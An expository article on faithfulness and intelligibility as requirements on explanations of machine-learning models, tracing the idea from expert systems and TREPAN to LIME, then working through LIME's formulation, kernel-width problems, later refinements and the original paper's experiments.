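# Faithfulness and human intelligibility as requirements on explanations of AI models

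## The two requirements and where they came from

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data instead of handwritten rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a set of examples. The model can then produce outputs for new cases. Its inputs are called features. For a medical model, they might be a patient's age, temperature and symptoms, and for a model that rates film reviews, the words of the review. A model that sorts cases into classes, such as "flu" and "no flu", is called a classifier. Many accurate models are black boxes, which means that users can see the outputs but do not understand how the model reaches them, often because the calculation uses a large quantity of numbers that mean little individually.

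People who ask for an explanation of such a model usually want it to be faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reaches its output, and intelligible, meaning that the intended reader can understand it. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the other. A full printout of a network's numbers is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is useless to nearly everyone. A fluent sentence about fever and aching joints may be clear and have no connection with what the model computed.

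Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed an algorithm around faithfulness and intelligibility called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME produces a short list of the symptoms that influenced the prediction, each with a weight. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor compares the list with what she knows about flu and decides whether to act on the prediction.

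In the field's terms, that list is a feature attribution, because it scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure produces it for a model that already exists. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, such as a short set of rules, whose computation people can follow. The list is local because it covers this patient and cases close to hers, whereas a global explanation covers the whole model. LIME obtains the weights by fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, here only for this patient and similar cases.

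A researcher can count how often a surrogate's outputs match those of the original model. This agreement is called fidelity, and it is narrower and easier to measure than faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues use the two words interchangeably, but two programs can agree on every output and still work quite differently.

### Trust, and four desired characteristics

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to help people decide whether to trust a model, and they distinguished two kinds of trust. A user may trust a single prediction enough to act on it, as a doctor might, or trust the model as a whole to behave reasonably once it is in use. The usual evidence for the second kind is accuracy on held-out data, which are examples that developers kept back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this evidence was insufficient on its own. They cite a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated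 strongly with the diagnosis in both the training data and the held-out data. A model that relies on the ID numbers will score well on both sets and then fail on new patients. The fault would be hard to find by looking at raw predictions, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons would reveal it.

Accuracy may also be the wrong target. A company that recommends articles might prefer a somewhat less accurate model if the more accurate one relies on features typical of clickbait, which could drive readers away in the long run. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model relies on such features.

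The argument depends on both requirements. If the doctor's list is unfaithful, she is checking reasons that played no part in the prediction, so her approval of them is no reason to trust it. If the list is unintelligible, she cannot apply her medical knowledge to it. Increasing trust is a questionable aim, though. Ribeiro and colleagues mention earlier findings that explanations made people more accepting of film recommendations and automated systems, but a persuasive false explanation might do that too. Their ID number example is a better argument because the explanation helps someone withhold trust.

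From this they drew up a list of desired characteristics for any method of explanation. They called two of them "essential".

The first essential criterion is interpretability, their word for intelligibility. An explanation must give the reader a qualitative understanding of how the inputs relate to the output, and it must take the reader's limits into account. On this view, no model is interpretable just because of its type. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, is among the simplest, yet nobody can take in one with thousands of weights. Interpretability also depends on the audience. Machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while laypeople will probably do better with a handful of weighted features.

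The second requirement is local fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, so they asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. A locally faithful explanation need not be globally faithful, because a feature that matters a great deal across all patients may hardly matter for one of them, and vice versa. A globally faithful explanation would also be locally faithful, but they regarded producing globally faithful explanations that people can read as an unsolved problem for complex models.

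The other two characteristics are more practical. The method should be model-agnostic, meaning that it treats the model as a black box and so works on any model, including types not yet invented. A developer choosing between two very different models can then compare explanations of the same kind. The method should also give a global perspective. LIME does this by choosing a few individual explanations that together represent the model's behaviour, because users will not read hundreds of them.

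### Expert systems

The two requirements are much older than LIME, but one citation about their history leads to an unrelated concept. In a footnote, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) credits the term "faithful interpretability" to *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics* (Harrington, Morley and colleagues, 1985), an edited volume on mathematical logic. Its chapters cover topics such as set theory and nonstandard models, and none of their titles concerns explaining a model's predictions. In logic, one formal theory interprets another when a translation turns every theorem of the second into a theorem of the first, and the interpretation is faithful when no non-theorem becomes a theorem. *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (Visser, 2018) attributes a theorem about this relation to Friedman, which is presumably why the footnote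 cites the book.

A better origin is the work on expert systems, programs that give specialist advice from knowledge encoded by hand. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) argued that such programs must explain and justify what they do in terms the user can understand. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess, and patients vary widely in their tolerance, so a physician has good reason to question a recommended dose.

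In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask their questions aloud. He did not analyse the transcripts formally, but he picked out questions about the program's method, the medical reasons for a step, and the meaning of a term. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal.

Programmers at the time had two main ways of answering. They could write the answers in advance and store them as text, which Swartout called canned text. This reads well, but if a programmer changes the code without updating the text, the explanation no longer matches the program. Or they could have the computer translate its own code, and the record of the steps it had carried out, into English. This explanation automatically stays consistent with the code, but it can be hard to understand. For a patient with myxedema,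 a thyroid condition, the Advisor printed that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was the program's record-keeping, and it only hinted at what mattered to the physician, which was that the dose was about to be reduced.

The conflict between the two requirements was already clear thirty-five years before LIME. Canned text was readable but not guaranteed to be true, while translated code was true but nearly unreadable. Swartout's main complaint, however, was that only canned text could justify a step, because the program did not contain the medical reasons for it. Just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for, a program can lower a dose without any record of why high calcium makes digitalis dangerous.

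His remedy, a system named XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to write the advice program from a store of medical facts and treatment principles. The automatic programmer recorded how it turned each general goal into specific steps, and XPLAIN drew its justifications from that record. This worked because people had supplied the medical reasons. A model trained on data has no such store. LIME's list shows the doctor which symptoms counted, and she has to judge whether they should have.

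This work continued in the Explainable Expert Systems framework. According to Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, the framework was designed to capture justifications, general problem-solving strategies and the system's terminology, which correspond fairly closely to the questions from 1979. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991), from the same project, lists nine requirements. The first is fidelity, which means that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to earn trust. LIME shares both the criterion of fidelity and the motive of earning trust. Moore and Paris credited the point to Swartout and concluded from it that the explaining component must compose its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems, with no canned text.

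What LIME treats as one requirement, intelligibility, Moore and Paris divided among several:

- Naturalness: explanations should be coherent and follow the patterns of human discourse, over a whole dialogue as well as within one answer.
- Responsiveness: the system should be able to answer follow-up questions, since people who seek advice often fail to understand the first answer.
- Flexibility: it should have more than one way of explaining the same thing.
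- Sensitivity: the explanation should depend on the user's knowledge and goals and on what has already passed between user and system.

The remaining four concern the builder more than the reader: drawing on several sources of knowledge, extending to new types of question, moving to new subject areas, and learning from experience.

Their own system shows what sensitivity meant in practice. An adviser on programming style recommended that a user replace one command with another because the second works on any "generalized variable". The system kept a record of what each user knew, and this user did not know the term, so it added a definition. LIME does not keep such a record. It gives a single display, and the reader cannot ask follow-up questions, so the 1991 idea of intelligibility was more demanding in this respect.

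### TREPAN: a tree that imitates a network

The builders of an expert system could draw faithful explanations directly from its knowledge, which was written in readable form. A neural network's knowledge lies instead in the strengths of connections between many simple units, so explanations of it must be made faithful in some other way. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik imitated the network and measured how closely the imitation matched it. They aimed to produce a description that people can comprehend (intelligibility) and that classifies cases in the same way as the network (faithfulness).

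Their algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, in which each answer to a question about a case leads to another question or to a classification. TREPAN passes the training examples through the network, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a tree to reproduce those assignments rather than the true labels that an ordinary tree-growing algorithm learns from.

It begins with a single node and adds questions where they promise the largest gain in fidelity. For each candidate node *n* it computes

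f(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach(*n*) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(*n*) is the estimated share of those on which tree and network agree. Suppose that 40% of cases arrive at one node and the tree already agrees with the network on 90% of them; the score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If another node receives only 10% of cases but agreement there is 50%, the score is 0.05, and TREPAN expands that node first.

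A question can take the form "do at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold?", for instance at least two out of three symptoms. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. Few real examples reach the nodes deep in a tree, so the algorithm generates more that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node. It draws each feature's value at random from a distribution modelled on the training data, then labels each case with the network's output. TREPAN can therefore get as many labelled cases as it needs, without access to the network's interior. Craven and Shavlik noted that the method could also extract trees from other opaque systems, so it is a precedent for the model-agnostic requirement too.

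A branch ends when, with high probability, nearly all the cases that reach it belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing at a fixed size, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes, or 15 questions. They explained that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network with high fidelity, and the limit lets the user control how comprehensible the tree remains.

They tried TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), recognising protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. In the table, accuracy is the share of test cases classified correctly, and fidelity is the share on which the tree and the network agree.

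| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes | Symbols in the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter problem. They were less consistent as explanations of the networks. On the promoter problem, the tree and the network disagreed on about one case in seven, and the tree matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network, so it was a slightly better guide to promoters than to the network. The fidelity score also doesn't show whether the network does anything internally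 that resembles the tests in the tree.

The evidence on comprehensibility is thinner. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility problematic to measure and instead counted each tree's internal nodes and the symbols in its questions. The two counts disagree. On the promoter data, TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes than those of C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm (9.2 against 11.2), but about twice as many symbols (23.8 against 11.2), because a question of the "at least *m* of *n*" form packs several conditions into one node. Craven and Shavlik did not test the trees on human readers, so we don't know which of the two a physician or biologist would find easier to understand.

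### From the whole model to one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues cite TREPAN among earlier methods that learn a readable model from another model's predictions, and say that none of them explicitly accounts for people's cognitive limitations. That is unfair to TREPAN, which has a 15-node limit for this reason. LIME did change the scope of the explanation and the terms in which it is written.

TREPAN's tree has to approximate the network across all inputs, so a more complicated network needs a larger tree. LIME approximates a model only near a single case, where even a complicated model may behave simply enough for a few weighted features to describe it. The explanation can therefore be short without losing as much fidelity.

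The second change is that LIME's explanations don't have to use the model's own input features. TREPAN builds a tree of questions about those features, and its only control on intelligibility is the size of the tree. This works when the features are symptoms or votes, but many later models receive text as word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words) or images as grids of colour values. A tree of 15 questions about such numbers would be small but unintelligible. LIME adds a choice of vocabulary, so an explanation can refer to whole words or patches of an image.

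Because the explanation is local, the weights on sneezing and headache hold only for one patient and similar cases, and the doctor can't tell from the list how similar a case must be. The model may make the same prediction for another patient with the same headache, but for different reasons. To judge the model as a whole, the doctor needs several well-chosen lists and has to work out the general pattern herself.

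## How LIME computes an explanation

LIME turns fidelity and intelligibility into one optimisation problem. Let *f* be the black-box model and *x* the case that needs explaining. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(*x*) as

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)].

*G* is a family of simple models, such as all linear models or all decision trees, and *g* is one member of it. "Argmin" means the member for which the sum in brackets is smallest. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, with πₓ setting how much each nearby input counts, so a lower L means greater local fidelity. Ω measures the complexity of *g*, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, and is included to favour intelligible explanations.

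Like TREPAN's 15-node limit, Ω controls only the size of the explanation. The rest of intelligibility depends on which family *G* people choose, and what they allow the explanation to refer to, before the optimisation starts.

Adding L to Ω also requires deciding how much the error must fall to justify one extra word. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this decision in the version they built by capping the explanation's length. Ω is zero for a linear model with up to K non-zero weights and infinite for one with more, so LIME looks for the most faithful list of at most K items. They suggested that K could vary with how much the user can handle, but they kept it constant.

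### From one case to a list of weights

LIME first splits the case into components, which are the distinct words of a text or the superpixels of an image (connected patches of similar pixels). It then represents the case as a row of 1s, with a 1 for each component. Ribeiro and colleagues call this row the interpretable representation. Changing a 1 to a 0 removes that component, and LIME converts every altered row back into a text or an image before running the model on it.

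LIME can delete a word from a text, but it can't leave a hole in an image, so it fills the patch with a colour. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, while the software's default is the patch's average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The choice can matter a great deal. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability and covered every patch except the one LIME had ranked highest. The probability was still 77% when they used average colours, but it fell to 9% when they used black, and the network then rated "Siberian husky" more likely. Switching to black also reversed the order of the two most important patches in LIME's explanation. A patch's weight therefore measures the difference between the patch and its replacement.

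Next, LIME creates many altered versions of the case. For text, the software randomly chooses how many words to delete and then which ones, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes. It deletes every occurrence of each chosen word. By default, the software makes 5,000 such texts and records the model's output for each.

Versions close to the original should count for more, so each version *z* gets a proximity weight:

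πₓ(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. The weight is 1 for the original, about 0.37 at a distance of σ, and about 0.02 at twice that distance. LIME then fits a linear model *g* that makes the weighted squared loss as small as possible:

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²,

where *z*′ is the row of ones and zeros that corresponds to *z*. The weights of *g* are the explanation.

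The cap makes this harder because a review with 50 distinct words has nearly 16 million possible sets of six, too many to try in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut they call K-LASSO. Lasso is a kind of regression that penalizes the absolute size of each weight, and a strong penalty makes most weights exactly zero. K-LASSO uses Lasso at a range of penalty strengths to select K words, then drops the penalty and fits weights for those words alone by ordinary least squares. The result is an approximation, so a different set of K words may fit better.

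The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends mainly on how long the model takes to run. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees (1,000 in this case). Explaining one image prediction by Inception, a large neural network, took about ten minutes.

### Choosing cases that represent the model

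SP-LIME (submodular pick) selects a few explanations, up to the number a user is willing to read. Together they are meant to give a global view of the model.

It begins by running LIME on every available case and putting the absolute values of the weights in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each word. Word *j* then gets a global importance

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij),

which is large for words that matter in many explanations. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME adds cases one at a time, each time taking the one that increases coverage most.

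In a toy example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the algorithm picks two of five documents to show the user. It first picks the second document, which contains the most important word. The third would then add nothing, because the user has already seen both of its words, so the algorithm picks the last document, which has new ones. Finding the best possible set is computationally intractable in general, but coverage has diminishing returns (submodularity), which guarantees that this step-by-step choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

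Coverage measures how many important words the user sees, not how well the user could describe the model. Because W holds absolute values, a word that raises the probability in one review and lowers it in another counts as fully covered once either review is in the set, and the user might never see the other review. SP-LIME also inherits any errors in the individual explanations.

### A worked example: "not bad"

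The following example, including its proximity weights, is invented and simple enough to calculate by hand. A model estimates the probability that the two-word review "not bad" is positive. There are only four ways to keep or delete the words, so we can list them all instead of sampling.

| Input | Model's probability of "positive" | Proximity weight | Linear fit, equal weights | Linear fit, proximity weights |
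|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Suppose first that all four inputs count equally. The two inputs with "not" average 0.6 and the two without it average 0.3, so "not" gets a weight of 0.30. The two inputs with "bad" and the two without it both average 0.45, so "bad" gets a weight of 0.00. A reader would conclude that "bad" had no effect, although deleting it from the review halves the probability.

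With the proximity weights, the best linear model starts from 0.10 and adds 0.46 for "not" and 0.16 for "bad". It comes closer to the model being explained on the full review (0.72 against 0.8) but does much worse on the empty text, which now has little weight. Its weighted loss is 0.064.

If the cap allows only one word, the best choice is "not", and the loss rises to about 0.076, so the shorter list is a little less faithful. Removing the error completely requires an interaction term, which applies only when both words are present. The exact formula starts from 0.5, subtracts 0.1 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", and adds 0.8 if both occur. Its loss is zero, but it has three entries instead of two, and the reader has to combine them.

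The exact formula also reverses the signs in the two-word list. In the formula, each word on its own makes the review less likely to be classified as positive, and only the combination makes it more likely, whereas in the list both words count in favour. The list fairly summarises what happens when someone deletes a word from "not bad", but a reader could easily take it to mean that "bad" on its own makes a positive classification more likely.

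### Limits that come with the design

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure, noting that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They propose estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled inputs and showing the user the estimate. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For the proximity-weighted fit to "not bad", R² is about 0.63. A doctor who saw that figure beside a list of symptoms would know that the list left out a good deal, but wouldn't know what was missing.

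Interactions of this kind also occur in real models. In Sokol and Flach's photograph of the dog, LIME gave the two most important patches weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. According to the linear model, uncovering the second patch when the first is already visible should raise the probability by about 30 percentage points. It rose by 4, from 77% to 81%. The two patches lie side by side, and either one may be enough for the network to recognize a dog. Sokol and Flach replace the linear model with a small regression tree, which can represent interactions. For "not bad", a tree with four end points would reproduce all four probabilities.

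The other limit that Ribeiro and colleagues admit is that LIME's vocabulary may be unable to express the model's reason. If a model labels photographs "retro" when they have a sepia tone, no list of present and absent patches can express that reason, because the tone runs through the whole image. A better surrogate, such as a tree or even another neural network, wouldn't help, since it would have the same patches as inputs. Someone has to suspect that colour matters and add it to the vocabulary, because LIME provides no way of discovering that it matters.

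### What the weights correspond to

LIME computes its weights using random samples and several settings, so it isn't obvious what quantity they estimate. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) answers this for tables of numerical data by deriving formulas for the weights. It uses the easiest test case, a black box that is itself linear, where the right answer is known.

With tabular data, LIME by default divides the range of each feature into four parts containing equal shares of the training data. A component is "present" when a sampled value falls in the same part as the original value. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, the weight LIME gives a feature is on average proportional to the model's partial derivative, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes. Features that the linear model ignores therefore get a weight of zero, apart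 from sampling noise.

However, the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. In one test, the model took ten features and computed 10 times the first minus 10 times the second. These two features influence the output equally strongly, but LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation, although the model still used it as much as before.

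For a linear model, LIME's weight for a feature is the true coefficient multiplied by the difference between two proximity-weighted averages of the feature. One average covers the part of the feature's range that contains the original value, and the other covers the rest of the range. Changing the kernel width changes both averages. At some widths they can be equal, which makes the weight zero however large the true coefficient is.

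Garreau and von Luxburg also found that the surrogate's prediction for the explained case generally differs from the model's, even with unlimited samples. Dividing the features into ranges discards information, so LIME's linear surrogate can fail to reproduce a linear model. They concluded that users should not rely much on the size of the weights. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extended the formulas to tree-based models and some smooth non-linear ones.

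Images and text have their own formulas. For images, if the kernel is so wide that all samples count equally, Garreau and Mardaoui showed that the weight of patch *j* approaches

2 × (average output when patch *j* is present − average output overall).

For "not bad", this formula gives 2 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.30 for "not" and 2 × (0.45 − 0.45) = 0 for "bad", which are the equal-weight results in the table. If a detector outputs 1 when all of *p* patches are present and 0 otherwise, the same formula gives each patch a weight of 1/2^(*p*−1). The weight is 0.5 with two patches and about 0.06 with five, even though removing any one of the five would change the output from 1 to 0.

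For text, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives large positive weights to the words that such an all-or-nothing rule depends on and small weights to the others. They also showed that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise. Since a random forest is an average of trees, its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. These results support using LIME to find which features matter in simple models, but they give much less support to comparing one weight with another.

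### How wide the neighbourhood should be

If models behave more simply close to an input, a smaller neighbourhood should be better. The review "not bad" partly supports this. As the kernel narrows, inputs with one word missing count for far less than the original, and the empty text counts for far less still. The best linear fit then approaches 0.70 for "not" and 0.40 for "bad", the drops in probability from deleting each word alone. The weight on "bad" has now been 0.00, 0.16 and 0.40 for the same model and review. Only the kernel width changed, and each weight is correct for its own neighbourhood.

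Narrowing the width can also make the explanation useless. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a wine dataset. At a width of 0.1, every weight was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, R² stayed below about 0.6 at every width.

They traced the failure to the order of the steps. LIME generates its samples first, without regard to σ, and then weights them. Since a component can only be present or absent, even the nearest altered version is some distance from the original. As σ tends to zero, nearly all the weight settles on the original, and one point isn't enough to estimate any feature's effect, so the surrogate becomes a constant.

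The software's default regression method, ridge regression, makes this worse because it adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the "not bad" example, if inputs with one word missing have a very small proximity weight ε, the fitted weight for "not" is roughly 0.70 × ε/(ε + λ). This is half its proper size when ε equals λ, and close to zero when ε is much smaller than λ. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) identify the dominant penalty as a cause of both near-zero explanations and instability between runs.

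How common the problem is depends on how distance is measured, and accounts of LIME differ on this. Tan and colleagues use the default width for images, σ = 0.25, and measure distance by the number of missing patches. Removing one patch from an image with 20 then lowers the proximity weight to about one ten-millionth, so almost only the original image counts. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default software as using the same width, but with cosine distance, which depends on the share of patches missing, and a factor of 2 in the exponent. Under their formula, an image with one of its 20 patches removed has a weight of 0.99, and an image with half its patches removed still has a weight of 0.50, so the neighbourhood is hardly local. "LIME with default settings" can therefore mean very different things, and a reader needs to know the distance as well as the width.

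Gaudel and colleagues address this by drawing samples at a distance that already matches σ and allowing components to be partly present, for example by fading a patch towards black. As σ shrinks, the weights approach the model's gradient (its partial derivatives) instead of zero. For a neural network classifying time series, mean R² rose from 0.10 to 0.73 on one dataset and from 0.44 to 0.87 on another. But for one image network on handwritten digits, LIME scored slightly higher, at 0.57 against 0.56.

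More seriously, the remedy doesn't apply to text, because a word can't be partly present. It also fails at small widths for decision trees and random forests, whose output stays flat and then jumps. The gradient of such a model is zero almost everywhere, so a perfectly local explanation gives every feature a weight of zero, which is accurate but useless. Even for a smooth network, the best width differed between individual cases by a factor of up to 200.

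This leaves the user to choose the width, and the choice can affect whether a word counts for or against a prediction, as well as how much it counts. In one text that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to set the width. *BayLIME* (2020) reports the same difficulty. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats the width as a compromise, because in its tests a wider kernel gave explanations that were more repeatable but followed the model less closely.

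### Recent work on the choice of neighbourhood

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly changed how LIME samples or which surrogate it fits, while the kernel width is often still set by convention. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) runs LIME with a fixed width of 0.1 and 200 samples for each case. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still lists the width, the distance and the method of altering inputs as hard to tune, and notes that most work on LIME has focused on the surrogate.

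Two methods replace LIME's sampling. *ABLE* (2025) builds the local model from adversarial pairs, which it finds by searching for small changes that alter the model's classification. The neighbourhood then follows the boundary between classes, where a feature can change the decision. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples from a ball around the case and fits a nonlinear surrogate, so a feature's effect may differ between low and high values. At LIME's default width for tables, (3/4)√*n* for *n* features, its surrogate had significantly lower error than LIME's across all the datasets and classifiers tested. Part of that gain comes from using a nonlinear surrogate, which loses the convenience of one number per feature.

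A sample can also be close to the case but unrealistic. LIME usually alters features independently, so it may produce a patient with a combination of values that no real patient has. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that the model may behave differently on such samples than on real data, and that choosing a width gets harder as the number of features grows. An older alternative, MAPLE, weights real training cases instead of generating new ones. It uses an ensemble of trees to decide which cases are similar, so two patients with different measurements can be neighbours if the trees treat them alike.

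*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses MAPLE and argues that locality is a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should stand in for nearby alternatives, not purely a matter of geometry. On that view, no neighbourhood width is correct for every purpose. A doctor who wants to know what would change if this patient had no headache needs a different neighbourhood from one who wants to know how the model treats similar patients in general. Whoever supplies the weighted list of symptoms therefore has to state which inputs the weights describe.

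## What the LIME paper tested and found

Ribeiro and colleagues report six experiments on LIME, three with simulated users and three with people. Only the first measures faithfulness directly, by comparing explanations with the features a model uses. The other five measure whether explanations help with a task, such as choosing the better of two models. A simulated user is a program that reads every explanation perfectly, so only the experiments with people test intelligibility.

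### Recovering features the model really uses

There is normally nothing to check an explanation of a black box against, so Ribeiro and colleagues explained two models that people can read, a decision tree and a logistic regression. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each word and converts the total into a probability. They trained both models to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten features for any one review.

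They then had LIME list ten words per review and calculated recall, the share of the words the model actually used that LIME listed. Average recall was above 90% for both models on both sets of reviews.

Two other methods did worse than LIME. The greedy method deletes the word that contributes most to the prediction, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has deleted ten words. The Parzen method fits one smooth approximation to the whole model and lists the ten words to which that approximation is most sensitive. Parzen's recall was low overall. The greedy method did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect effects that single deletions miss.

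This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the right answer was known, but the conditions favoured LIME. Logistic regression is close to the kind of model LIME fits. Both models used only the presence or absence of words, as LIME's explanations did, so a problem like the one with the sepia photographs could not arise. LIME also had 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the software's default, and Ribeiro and colleagues tuned its settings by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that did best on data reserved for testing them.

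Recall is a lenient measure too. It ignores the sign and size of the weights, and if a model used only four words, the six wrong ones on LIME's list would not lower its score. The two-word list for "not bad" would have perfect recall, even though the signs of its weights are misleading.

The larger doubt is whether the result carries over to models people can't read. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) accept that a test on readable models measures faithfulness accurately, but point out that these simple models may not represent large neural networks. In their own test on neural networks, the word LIME ranked highest had no effect on the prediction in 3% to 15% of the reviews, depending on the network.

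### Simulated trust in single predictions

The second experiment did include opaque models. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy, to represent problems like leaked patient IDs. If deleting all the untrustworthy words from a review changed the model's classification, the prediction counted as untrustworthy. The simulated user had only the explanation, and distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy words listed there changed the surrogate's classification.

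The experiment therefore tests fidelity by checking whether the surrogate and the model respond alike when words are removed. Suppose "bad" is untrustworthy in the review "not bad". Deleting it lowers the model's score from 0.8 to 0.4, which flips the classification to negative, so the prediction is untrustworthy. The proximity-weighted surrogate's score falls only from 0.72 to 0.56, which is still positive, so the simulated user would wrongly trust the prediction.

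The table gives the average F1 scores over 100 runs. F1 combines the share of predictions the user trusted that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted. A perfect score is 100. The first figure in each cell is for books and the second for DVDs.

| Model | LIME | Parzen | Greedy | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6 / 96.6 | 84.0 / 87.0 | 53.7 / 52.4 | 14.6 / 14.2 |
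| Nearest neighbours | 94.5 / 91.8 | 87.6 / 81.7 | 47.4 / 58.1 | 14.8 / 14.3 |
| Random forest | 96.2 / 96.1 | 94.3 / 94.2 | 45.0 / 46.6 | 14.7 / 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 96.7 / 95.6 | 92.3 / 87.3 | 53.3 / 55.1 | 14.7 / 14.4 |

LIME's lead over Parzen was statistically significant throughout, but it was only about two points on the random forest, the one model that Ribeiro and colleagues describe as impossible to interpret. The much lower scores in the last two columns are largely due to the scoring rule. Greedy and random lists have no weights to subtract, so the simulated user distrusted a prediction if its list contained even one untrustworthy word. With a quarter of all features marked untrustworthy, a list of ten random words contains at least one of them about 94% of the time.

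The high scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 90% of the predictions were trustworthy, a user who trusted every one without reading anything would score about 95. Ribeiro and colleagues report neither the actual share of trustworthy predictions nor the score of such a user, so the comparison with Parzen is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Simulated choice between two models

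The third experiment imitated a developer choosing between two models that look equally accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could improve its accuracy on that data by relying on it. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the examples of both classes and so didn't help predict the class. They trained pairs of random forests until the two models' validation accuracy was within 0.1% but their test accuracy differed by at least 5%.

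The simulated user saw explanations of a few validation reviews and marked any artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method, and Parzen was only slightly better than chance. LIME did best when SP-LIME chose the reviews, especially if the user saw only a few.

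The program identified every artificial feature. A real developer would have to notice that a word did not belong, and the later experiments tested whether people could do this.

### Crowd workers choose a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues used the task of telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with posts taken from 20 Newsgroups, a well-known collection of online discussions. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, appears in about 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so a classifier can score well by relying on headers while learning little about religion.

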